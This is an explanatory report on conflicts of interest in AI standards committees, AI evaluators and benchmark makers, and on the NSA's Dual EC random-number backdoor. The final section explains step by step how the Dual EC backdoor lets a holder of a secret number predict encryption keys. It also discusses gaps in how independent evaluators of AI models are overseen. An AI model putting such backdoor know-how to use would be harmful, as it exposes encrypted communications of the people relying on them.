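All of this evidence comes from the bodies' own documents, which show what they require but not what they check. Under IEEE SA's manual, for instance, working groups should review declarations, but the manual does not show how many do so or how often a chair has questioned a declaration. A body with thin written rules may also vet people carefully in practice, for example by having its secretary phone every new expert's employer.

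W3C's experience suggests the gap can be wide. Someone had edited its DOM Core specification under a pseudonym years before Wilson's email. The email's recipient also had a working W3C account, and Wilson said he wasn't clear how it had been approved.

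## Who sits on AI standards committees, as far as it can be counted

JTC 21, the European committee behind EN 18286, has more than 200 experts, but no public list shows who employs them. A campaign group found that companies and consultancies supply more than half of the members it could identify, but according to the committee's own questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half.

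### The count from LinkedIn

The first count comes from *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels organisation that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The researchers had no membership list, so they searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". They added people whom other users' posts clearly described as taking part, and found a few more through sources such as conference speaker profiles.

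This gave them 143 names. Companies employed 54 of these people and consultancies 24, together 78 (55%). Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, 13 (9%) from civil society, and 29 from other groups. More than half of the company employees worked for European firms, most of which had a single representative. A few multinationals had several. The researchers found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, and two from Amazon.

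The Observatory acknowledges that its list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every person's membership, although several insiders told it the list looked accurate. Some kinds of members may well advertise their membership more than others, though the Observatory saw no reason to think so. Consultants sell their expertise and have an obvious reason to mention the committee on their profiles, while a company that wanted to avoid attention could ask its staff not to mention it.

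The sample cannot show on its own that industry had a majority, because the missing members could change the result. Suppose that JTC 21 had exactly 200 experts and that all 143 people in the sample belonged to it. If none of the other 57 worked for a company or consultancy, industry's share would be 78 out of 200, or 39%. If they all did, it would be 135, or 67.5%. But the European Commission, which could see the membership list, acknowledged at the time in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It defended this by saying that technical standards need industry's input.

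Some national standards bodies publish the members of their "mirror committees", the national groups that decide what position a country takes on JTC 21. The Corporate Europe Observatory counted these members too. Industry had more than half of the seats in France and Britain, and 30 of the 52 seats in the Netherlands. In France, 18% of members were academics and researchers and 4% came from civil society. In Britain, two of the 89 members came from civil society. These figures come from published lists, so they are more reliable than the LinkedIn sample, but they describe national committees, and countries that publish their lists may not be typical.

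Membership is also a poor guide to who writes the standards. An officer on one national committee, speaking anonymously, told the Observatory that about twenty people there follow AI standards and at most five write them. If that is typical, the affiliations of the few who write matter much more than whether industry has 45% or 55% of the members.

### The committee's questionnaire

JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched a questionnaire about members' nationality, gender and interests on 14 March 2025. The European Commission cited the questionnaire in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, saying that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. The task group's chair comes from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), so the group had no evident reason to understate industry's share.

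The results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform. In its reply, the Commission did not give a figure for each group, say how many experts answered, or explain why it had described industry as the majority 13 months earlier.

Both counts could be accurate if they sorted the same people differently. The Observatory put consultants next to companies because nobody outside knows who their clients are. The questionnaire's results include "independents", a label that a self-employed consultant might reasonably choose. In the Observatory's sample, 65 of the 143 people worked for neither companies nor consultancies. If only seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves independent, this group would have grown to 72, a bare majority. (This assumes that the 29 people in other groups would all have counted as public authorities, independents or similar.)

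Response rates could have the same effect. Suppose a committee has 110 members from companies and consultancies and 90 others. If half of the first group and two-thirds of the others answer a questionnaire, there will be 55 responses from the first group and 60 from the others. The others would then be 52% of respondents but 45% of the committee. On this committee, they would appear to be the majority whenever their response rate was more than about 1.22 times the first group's. A gap of that size is plausible, since people who worry about being outnumbered have more reason to answer a questionnaire about inclusiveness.

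The membership may also have changed. The Observatory gathered its names before the questionnaire began, and the Commission was funding grants to bring in more experts from civil society, universities and small firms.

The client secretly paying the consultant in the earlier example would not have appeared in either count. The Observatory would have listed the consultant under consultancies, and he could have described himself as independent in the questionnaire.

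Civil society members also have sponsors, though these payments are public. EU law recognises four organisations as representatives of small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, and all four have people following JTC 21. According to the European Commission, the EU pays the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year in operating grants and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000. These grants cover all their standards work, not only AI. Under the IEEE's definition of affiliation, their experts might have to declare the EU as well as their employer.

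### Colleagues who represent different countries

The Observatory's most serious claim is that some experts who seem independent of one another are not. An anonymous expert with long experience in AI standardisation described seeing people from seven countries express very similar opinions, which looked like agreement until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager".

A multinational can be represented in several national delegations without breaking any membership rule. It joins the national standards body in each country where it has an office, pays the fees and asks to send an expert. Where it has no office, it may pay a consultant to speak for it, according to the Observatory's sources. Participants at a JTC 21 meeting hear only each speaker's name and country, so a convenor could mistake one company's view for that of seven countries.

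The expert named no company, meeting or date, and may have seen this at a different standards body. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, gave a milder account under her own name. She had seen an expert defend a comment from someone who represented another country but worked for the same company. Neither account is evidence of sabotage. Colleagues often agree, and their employer may be easy to find on LinkedIn. Supporting a colleague's position is open advocacy if the others in the room know where both people work, and an undisclosed interest if they don't, even if nobody set out to deceive.

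In *Who decides what's trustworthy?*, Lund University researchers White and Larsson (2025) compare the Observatory's claims with their own experience at the Swedish standards body. They write that their experience "does not support (but neither does it disprove)" the claims. They suggest that some companies take part to undermine the rules, while others want a competitive advantage or have ethical aims. This is some evidence against the idea that large companies steer every national delegation. It is weaker evidence against the story of the seven countries, because someone on a single national committee would be unlikely to notice coordination across all of them.

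An expert who sat on both committees told the Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies pushed for the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the European standard on quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the European one. Other experts objected that the text didn't fit the AI Act, and JTC 21 agreed to go through it line by line and keep only what suited the European rules. The result was a separate standard, EN 18286, instead of the one the companies wanted.

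However, the dispute caused a delay of more than a year. Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies wanted such delays because they kept the work at the international level, where civil society is weaker. The interviewees offered no proof of intent, and an honest disagreement about whether the standard was suitable could have taken just as long.

### The argument over disclosure

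In May 2025 the Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which drafted EN 18286. On 16 July it made a broader complaint to the European Ombudsman, who registered it as case 1974/2025/MIK (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2025). In August the Commission department responsible for AI replied to the May request, saying it held neither the affiliations nor the minutes.

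The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. She sent the Commission 13 questions, including how many members represented each kind of interest. She also asked to inspect a list of the members' names and affiliations, including their companies.

The Commission could offer no official statistics on the interests represented in its February 2026 reply, because JTC 21's platform names only the national body behind each expert. The Commission had mentioned in its earlier letter to the Observatory that members can also see one another's contact details. A work email address would often reveal an expert's employer to other members, but not a consultant's client, and the public cannot see it.

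The Observatory bases its legal case on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards, because people should have free access to the law. The Observatory argues that these standards must therefore also be developed openly, especially when they affect fundamental rights. It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, and release minutes and working documents.

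The European Commission reads the judgments more narrowly. It argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it. In its view, drafts, minutes and experts' contributions have no legal effect, so the 2024 judgment does not require their disclosure. It also argues that releasing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that EU law requires it to refuse access in such cases unless there is an overriding public interest.

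The commercial objection is much stronger for drafts than for a list of employers. CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards, and free drafts might reduce sales, but a list of where the authors work seems unlikely to. Privacy is a more serious objection to publishing the list, and the Commission raised it, along with copyright, in its January 2025 letter. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct is also an obstacle because it limits what participants may reveal about one another.

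The Observatory also proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would shut out employees of companies that provide AI systems, and much of the expertise the committee needs. This is a good reason not to exclude people with interests, but not a reason to exempt them from declaring those interests. The IEEE requires disclosure without barring company employees.

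Anjinho was not satisfied and wrote in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on whether the public interest could also justify releasing minutes or lists of participants. The European Ombudsman asked for a meeting by 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more transparency from the standards bodies. One such means might be the Commission's formal request for the standards. The current request already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped different groups to participate.

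The inquiry led the European Ombudsman to send the Commission a request for more openness on 27 November 2026. The request went to the Commission because CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside the Ombudsman's remit. It is not legally binding, so any change depends on the Commission and then on the standards bodies. EN 18286 already had legal force when the Ombudsman made the request. Under the Commission's reading of the case law, the public interest in access now covers the finished text, but still not the names or employers of the people who wrote it.

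### Small drafting groups and a proposed reform

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote on delayed AI standards and to use small drafting groups. This makes a count of the whole committee even less informative, because someone has much more influence as one of five people in a drafting group than as one of 40 in a working group. But checking the interests of five people takes far less effort than checking those of 200.

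Outsiders have little chance of doing this themselves. The task group's public newsletter, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), says all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

In October 2026, the Commission proposed a reform of the whole European standards system. It wants to cut the average time for writing a standard from about six years to four, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani* (2026), a Romanian news report. The reform would strengthen the duties of European and national standards bodies to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and add new requirements on transparency and accountability. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to consider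 the proposal.

The transparency requirements would address the Observatory's complaint only if they included disclosure of individual experts' employers and clients, and Prompt Media does not mention any such duty. Wider participation would not ensure this disclosure either, since a new member from a university could also have an undisclosed client.

The proposal would also let companies use certain intermediate results to show that they comply with the law before the standard is finished. This could weaken the Commission's case for keeping drafts confidential, because the Commission has argued partly that unfinished standards have no legal effect, and these results would have one. Like skipping the formal vote, the change would also give drafters more power.

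### What a published list reveals

IEEE's web page *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee* lists 82 members with their affiliations, which JTC 21 keeps internal. Three of the members are from Alibaba, two from Huawei and two from Lenovo. If these seven all backed the same proposal, an outsider could at least tell which of them worked for the same company.

But 14 members give their affiliation as "Self" and three more have none listed, which together is about a fifth of the committee. By a rough count, 26 members list a company and another 26 a university or one of its institutes. If all 17 members without a named organisation worked for companies, the companies' share would rise from 32% to 52%. So even with a public list, it is impossible to be certain whether company employees are in the majority.

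"Self" can be a correct answer, as it is for the engineer in the earlier example who pays for her own participation. An employee who takes part in her own time and with her own money could also give it. The IEEE's rules would require her to declare her employer as well, but readers wouldn't see it because the page has only one column, for affiliation. A consultant hiding a client could also write "Self", and his entry would look the same as the engineer's.

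Publication does make such a lie riskier. A former colleague, a rival firm or a journalist who knew about the client could recognize the lie in the entry and report the consultant to the IEEE. On JTC 21, the same people might not even know he was a member.

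## What AI evaluators and benchmark makers have failed to disclose

Much AI testing takes place outside standards committees, in small organisations that build benchmarks or evaluate models. These organisations depend on developers for access to models and sometimes for money, and their staff often go on to work for developers. The best-documented disputes over these ties concern interests that someone hid, mentioned late or disclosed where few readers would look. None of these disputes has produced evidence that anyone deliberately weakened a test.

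### FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch paid mathematicians to write original problems and kept nearly all of them secret. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with under 2% for earlier models. Epoch's paper had not mentioned OpenAI until that day, when Epoch added a line thanking the company for supporting the benchmark.

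In January 2025 a pseudonymous user on the forum LessWrong pointed out that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and wrote that many of the people who worked on the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the funding or the access until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some, but not all, of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and had not named the company. Carina Hong, a mathematics student at Stanford, said six major contributors had told her they did not know OpenAI would have special access, and that most of them were not sure they would have taken part if they had known.

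Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He promised that future contributors would hear about funding, access and intended use at the outset. In a fuller account, Epoch then said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, but that Epoch would withhold the solutions to about 50 so that it could test models on problems whose answers OpenAI had never received. Under the IEEE's rules on affiliation, a confidentiality agreement would not have excused Epoch's initial failure to disclose.

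OpenAI's access gave it an opportunity to train o3 on the answers, but is not evidence that it did. Besiroglu said the two organisations had verbally agreed that OpenAI would not. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model itself. When OpenAI released a version of o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%. Epoch suggested ordinary reasons for the gap, such as more computing power in OpenAI's test and a different selection of problems. Epoch's failure, which it admitted, was therefore that it did not disclose an interest, so for the first month readers of the 25% figure had little reason to ask whether OpenAI had seen the answers.

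### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The Forum's founding members included Transluce, METR and RAND, and the European AI Office endorsed key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). The organisations that would have to follow the standard therefore helped to write it, which is common in standards work. Transluce, a non-profit research group, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

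AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its conditions: the evaluator must have enough model access, computing power and time, and decides the scope, methods and presentation of results. Evaluators can fill in a checklist of these conditions and publish it with their report.

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) added conditions for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. The table compares the two documents on conflicts of interest.

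| Subject | AEF-1 | Letter on embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The company under evaluation had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator (section 2.2) | No frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator |
| Payment | The ban on financial control applies | No reward that depends on the findings, and no other significant business with frontier companies |
| Employment | The evaluator states whether staff on the evaluation simultaneously work for the company or its direct competitors (section 2.4(5)) | General duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts |
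| Equity | Disclosure of a competitor's stake in the evaluator (section 2.4(3)); recusal of staff who own shares in the evaluated company, or whose immediate family do | General duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts |
| Other conflicts | Clear disclosure of potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation (section 2.4) | General duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts |

The recusal rule is stricter than anything the IEEE or CEN and CENELEC require of committee members. It would bar the engineer in the earlier example, who pays her own way but owns shares in a developer, from taking part in any evaluation of that developer. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) call the rule strong guidance on financial conflicts.

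### Past jobs and job offers

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman is much less impressed. His November 2026 blog post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, maps the movement of money and staff between AI companies, charities and the Forum's twelve members. People involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1, which he then criticised in a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

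His best-supported criticism is that the employment question covers only people who "simultaneously" work for a developer, so an evaluator who left the company last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Rules elsewhere usually cover past interests. The scientific journal *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the 48 months before a paper's submission.

Bak-Coleman gives two examples of evaluators who had previously worked for the company they evaluated. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not show his earlier job. Luke Hewitt had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks and contributed to its safety document on the model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Both men had mentioned these connections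 on their own websites, but a reader would have to look up each author to find them, and AEF-1's employment question would not prompt the evaluator to disclose them.

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic was improving its AI. One of the assessors was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks but answered "No" to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment. That answer was correct, which supports Bak-Coleman's point about the question. But section 2.4 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts in general, and job talks with the company under evaluation would seem to qualify, so the gap is more in the checklist than in the standard as a whole.

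METR's own policy is broader than the checklist. METR asks staff to describe in full any potential conflict and what the person who has it contributed. Staff then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment" (quoted by Bak-Coleman). Some readers probably would trust it less in this case, since a company about to go public can offer new staff valuable equity.

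It is hard to say which result would have helped METR, the assessor. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Investors might welcome that finding, but it was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown.

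Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give about its estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on commercial and safety grounds. So outsiders know about the assessor's interest but can't fully check whether it affected the result.

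### Competitors, relatives and donors

AEF-1 bars only the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator. Bak-Coleman points out that OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, as long as the evaluator disclosed OpenAI's stake. The Forum's later letter closes most of this gap for embedded evaluators by ruling out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company.

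A smaller stake could still be allowed. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a minority investor does not obviously "own" a company in the letter's sense. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on recommendations involving that manufacturer.

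The dispute over relatives is partly about definitions. Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company and then evaluates it. He says no specific question in the checklist would catch this. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the recusal rule covers shares held by an "immediate family member". A sister would count under many ordinary definitions of that phrase, but not under one limited to spouses and dependants. AEF-1 could settle this by naming siblings and parents.

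Bak-Coleman also objects that the evaluators' donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His first post describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that pay for evaluators. Many of these charities are connected to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. He expects the reply that some donors have put their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, because the public has to be able to trust it.

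Bak-Coleman's argument is about influence and appearances, and he does not identify any case in which a donor changed a finding. He used AI extensively to map the connections and asks readers to report errors. Still, an evaluator could list its main donors' known stakes in AI companies with little effort, and readers could judge for themselves.

Donations may also be safer than the alternatives. METR is funded by donations and says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and tokens (credit for using their models). In their study of evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues count a charitable grant as leaving the evaluator in control of its resources for the funded period, and a provider's credits as giving it only partial control. By that measure, METR depends more on the companies' gifts than on its donors'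 money, although a donor can also decline to renew a grant.

Disclosure can't easily fix the problems that arise when evaluators depend on developers for access. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may fear that the developer won't invite it back, even if nobody has threatened this. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and companies. An evaluator could disclose that it hopes for more access, but readers would learn little from this because nearly all evaluators hope for the same.

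### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up to assess the evidence on AI, has also met criticism over its members' interests. In July 2026 five researchers at Umeå University responded to its preliminary report in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They complain that the report contains no declarations of individual members' interests. The report names the funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not give the amounts, the conditions, or how much of the support was in kind.

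Like ISO's experts, the panel's forty members serve in a personal capacity, so readers cannot tell from their membership who employs them or what they own. The EU's scientific panel, by contrast, must publish its experts' declarations of interests. Tucker and colleagues also worry about governments, because member states appoint the forty members from a list drawn up by the Secretary-General, and it is unclear whether those states can influence the members' reports.

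The researchers' complaint is about missing information, and they stress that none of this is evidence of capture. The UN could largely answer the complaint by publishing a page for each member. They also note that the panel criticises developers for assessing their own systems but relies heavily on their evidence for its own claims about what AI can do. Perfect declarations from members would not solve that problem, because the bias could lie in the data.

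### What recent proposals would add

A public register of interests would list each evaluator's employers, clients, shareholdings and funders in one place. Cunningham's and Hewitt's past work would then be easy to find. Tucker and colleagues want this kind of itemised disclosure for the UN panel. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors of AI companies be required to disclose financial relationships, and that contract terms be standard so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor. The paper's first page shows that several of its authors work for evaluators, including METR and Transluce. These evaluators would have to follow the rules, but they would also gain business if audits became common.

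Their proposal also includes cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors in either direction. This would address both gaps in AEF-1's employment question. Someone who had just left OpenAI could not audit it, and an assessor would have less reason to please Anthropic if they had to wait before taking a job there. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) also suggests cooling-off periods, along with vetting of personnel, but mainly to protect the developer's intellectual property. Vetting designed for that purpose would screen for people who might leak secrets, and could easily pass someone who was too friendly to the company.

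The main drawback of a cooling-off rule is that it can leave too few evaluators. In an invented example, a country has 60 qualified evaluators, 24 of whom recently left one of three AI developers, eight from each. A rule that excludes only former staff of the company under evaluation leaves 52 evaluators. If the rule also excludes former staff of the company's competitors, as Bak-Coleman's argument suggests it should, it leaves 36. Kalkar and colleagues report that the real pool is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of AI companies. A compromise might be to let people with recent ties explain the technology but not write the conclusions, much like the rule for the heart specialists.

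Kalkar and colleagues would also change who pays evaluators. They focus on independent verification organisations, which would check AI systems under a public licence. Developers would have to pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose the evaluator and pay for completed stages of work, whatever the findings. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they evaluate. Tech Policy Press's earlier *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also proposed a pooled fund, but one started by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Kalkar and colleagues want neither companies nor evaluators to govern the fund.

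To address the problem of access, they also propose letting evaluators report that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer could not pass by withholding information. This works best if the law makes evaluation compulsory, since a developer that volunteers can still stop inviting critics.

US states began to legislate on AI auditing in 2026. Charnock and colleagues report that Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest developers of advanced AI to hire an outside auditor to check each year, from 2028, that they comply with the law. According to Kalkar and colleagues, California will designate verification organisations under SB 813 but won't require developers to use them, and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register by 2029.

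Kalkar and colleagues admit that political and ideological conflicts of interest are harder to identify and contain than financial ones, and call for more research. An evaluator who believes that AI could soon kill everyone might read an ambiguous result as alarming, while one who thinks such fears are overblown might dismiss it. Neither would have anything to enter in a register of interests. Recusing everyone with strong opinions about AI would exclude many of the people who know most about it.

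The paper cites a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology that evaluators and company staff share social circles and ideas about risk, which could lead to an ideological "monoculture". It takes its own position too, arguing that evaluation focuses too much on catastrophic risks and too little on everyday harms. Its main safeguard is a record that connects each finding to the exact system tested, the evidence and the analytical choices, so that someone with different opinions can check the finding without evaluators having to be free of values.

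## Sabotage by a trusted member: the Dual EC encryption standard

Dual EC is a method of generating random numbers for encryption. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed it, and ANSI's committee for financial standards, ISO and NIST all adopted it between 2005 and 2007. Anyone who knew a particular secret number could predict what Dual EC would produce. Cryptographers widely believe that the NSA, which breaks other people's codes as well as protecting American secrets, knew that number. If so, this was covert sabotage by a government agency that all the other participants knew and most trusted.

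### What a random-number generator does

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, which is a secret number. An attacker who can predict the key can read the message, however good the scrambling is.

Computers collect a little true randomness from physical events and stretch it with a random-number generator. The generator keeps a secret number called its state. Whenever a program needs random numbers, the generator calculates an output from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. Some outputs become secret keys, but the computer sends others openly, for example as a one-time label at the start of a secure connection to a website. It must therefore be impossible to work out the state from an output, because anyone who did could calculate every later output, including the keys.

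### The back door in small numbers

Dual EC uses two fixed points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding $s$ copies of $P$ gives $s\cdot P$. This is quick to calculate, but nobody knows a practical way to recover $s$ from $s\cdot P$ on a curve of the size used in the standard.

From the state $s$, the generator outputs $s\cdot Q$ and takes $s\cdot P$ as its next state. (Strictly, it uses one coordinate of each point.) Now suppose someone knows a number $d$ such that $P=d\cdot Q$. They can multiply the output by $d$ and get the next state:

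$$d\cdot(s\cdot Q)=s\cdot(d\cdot Q)=s\cdot P.$$

The same trick works with ordinary numbers if we replace multiplication on the curve with powers and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Let $Q=5$ and $d=3$. Then $5^3=125$, which leaves a remainder of 10, so $P=10$. Suppose the generator's state is 7.

- The generator outputs $5^7$, which leaves 17.
- Its next state is $10^7$, which leaves 14.
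- The attacker sees the 17 and calculates $17^3$, which also leaves 14.

The attacker now knows the state and can calculate the next output, $5^{14}$, which leaves a remainder of 13. Someone who knew only $P$ and $Q$ would first have to find which power of 5 gives 10. That takes three tries here, but around $2^{128}$ steps on the real curve.

The real standard also discards 16 of each output's 256 bits, so the attacker has to try up to $2^{16}=65{,}536$ values for the missing part. In the small example, suppose the generator reveals only the last digit of each output. The attacker sees a 7, so the full output could be 7 or 17. An output of 7 would make the next state 21 and the next output 14, while an output of 17 would make the next state 14 and the next output 13. When the generator then reveals a 3, the attacker knows that the earlier output was 17.

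Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, summarise tests that they and other researchers ran on real encryption software. Nobody outside the NSA is known to have the real $d$, so the researchers replaced $P$ and $Q$ with points whose $d$ they had chosen themselves. They attacked the protocol that protects web traffic. A cluster of 16 processors broke a connection made with one version of BSAFE, a software library from the company RSA Security, in under three seconds. Breaking a connection made with Microsoft's library took between one and three hours, depending on how much traffic the attacker could see. Another library, OpenSSL, had a bug that stopped Dual EC from working, so the researchers had to fix the bug before they could attack the library.

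### From the NSA to three standards bodies

Dual EC entered the standards process through X9, an ANSI-accredited committee that writes standards for the financial industry. X9 began work on random numbers in 1998 and added the NSA's design to its draft in 2003. Few outsiders could examine it there. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, explain that academic cryptographers do much of the checking of proposals at NIST, but few universities pay for ANSI membership and only national bodies can join ISO. They consider it clever of the NSA to have started with ANSI and ISO.

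ISO already had a draft without Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 voting countries approved it in 2003. Only the United States objected to the whole document. It attached a 153-page replacement, taken from the X9 work, that contained Dual EC and its two points in full. In 2005, ISO published a standard that included them.

NIST was writing its own version in parallel, with much the same text. Several NSA employees took part in NIST's public workshop in July 2004, but Don Johnson, an engineer from the security company Entrust, presented Dual EC. Bernstein and colleagues found no document published at the time that named the NSA as the source.

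John Kelsey, one of NIST's two authors, asked Johnson by email that October where $Q$ came from. Johnson answered that $Q$ was in essence the public key for some random private key. In the small example, the private key would be 15, because $10^{15}$ leaves 5. Anyone who knows the private key can easily calculate $d$. Johnson added that $Q$ could also be generated another way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later wrote that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

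Two employees of Certicom, a Canadian encryption company, had found the back door by January 2005. They applied for patents on ways to use it and to avoid it. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft told the X9 group about it the same year. According to Kelsey's December 2013 slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, the back door did not seem like a real threat when the group discussed it. The NSA said it had generated the points in a secure, classified way, and that it wanted devices already using them to qualify for government certification.

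NIST responded with a compromise that let users generate their own $P$ and $Q$. But the standard advised against doing so, and only products that used the NSA's points could be certified. Kelsey knew of nobody who had used the option.

A separate warning came in 2006, when the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen showed that Dual EC's outputs were measurably biased. Two researchers in Eindhoven soon improved his attack. The obvious remedy was to discard more of each output, which would also have closed the back door by leaving the attacker too many missing bits to guess. NIST published the standard that June without fixing the bias.

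In March 2007 NIST changed one step of the algorithm. In the first version, a user who mixed extra data into the state at each request often broke the back door by accident. The new version updated the state once more after each request, which made the back door work again. The official reason was to limit the damage if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues argue that a simpler and more efficient change would have limited that damage without helping an attacker.

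In August 2007, Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow publicly warned of the possible back door at a cryptography conference. The security writer Bruce Schneier told readers of *Wired* not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept the standard. It then issued 73 certificates for products containing Dual EC between July 2008 and March 2014, according to Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog post *NIST's cryptographic standardization process* (2014).

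On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and *ProPublica* published reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Within days NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual EC. It removed the algorithm from a draft revision in April 2014 and from the final text in June 2015, according to the researchers' project page, *Dual EC DRBG*.

### What is proven and what is disputed

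It is mathematically certain that whoever knows $d$ can predict the generator, and that whoever chose the points could have kept $d$. The tests on real software show that knowing $d$ would have been useful in practice, but not that the NSA kept it or ever used it.

The leaked documents are evidence of intent. One describes a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption systems and influence standards. The *New York Times* reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness in a standard from 2006, and that the agency had privately called its effort to get the standard adopted internationally "a challenge in finesse". The newspaper's first article did not name Dual EC, but its description fitted no other standard. According to an archived copy of Wikipedia's article *Dual EC DRBG*, the memos also describe the NSA as becoming the standard's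 sole editor. This is hard to reconcile with the drafts, which contain Kelsey's notes. The memo's author may have been exaggerating or referring only to the part on Dual EC.

The NSA's side has come mainly from Richard George, a former technical director at the agency. He said in 2014 that the NSA wanted Dual EC for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and was happy for others to pick their own points. That would explain why the algorithm was in the standard, but not why Johnson could not talk about a safer way to generate $Q$ or why certified products had to use the NSA's points. Random-number generators on different machines do not have to match, so existing devices would still have worked with new ones that used different points.

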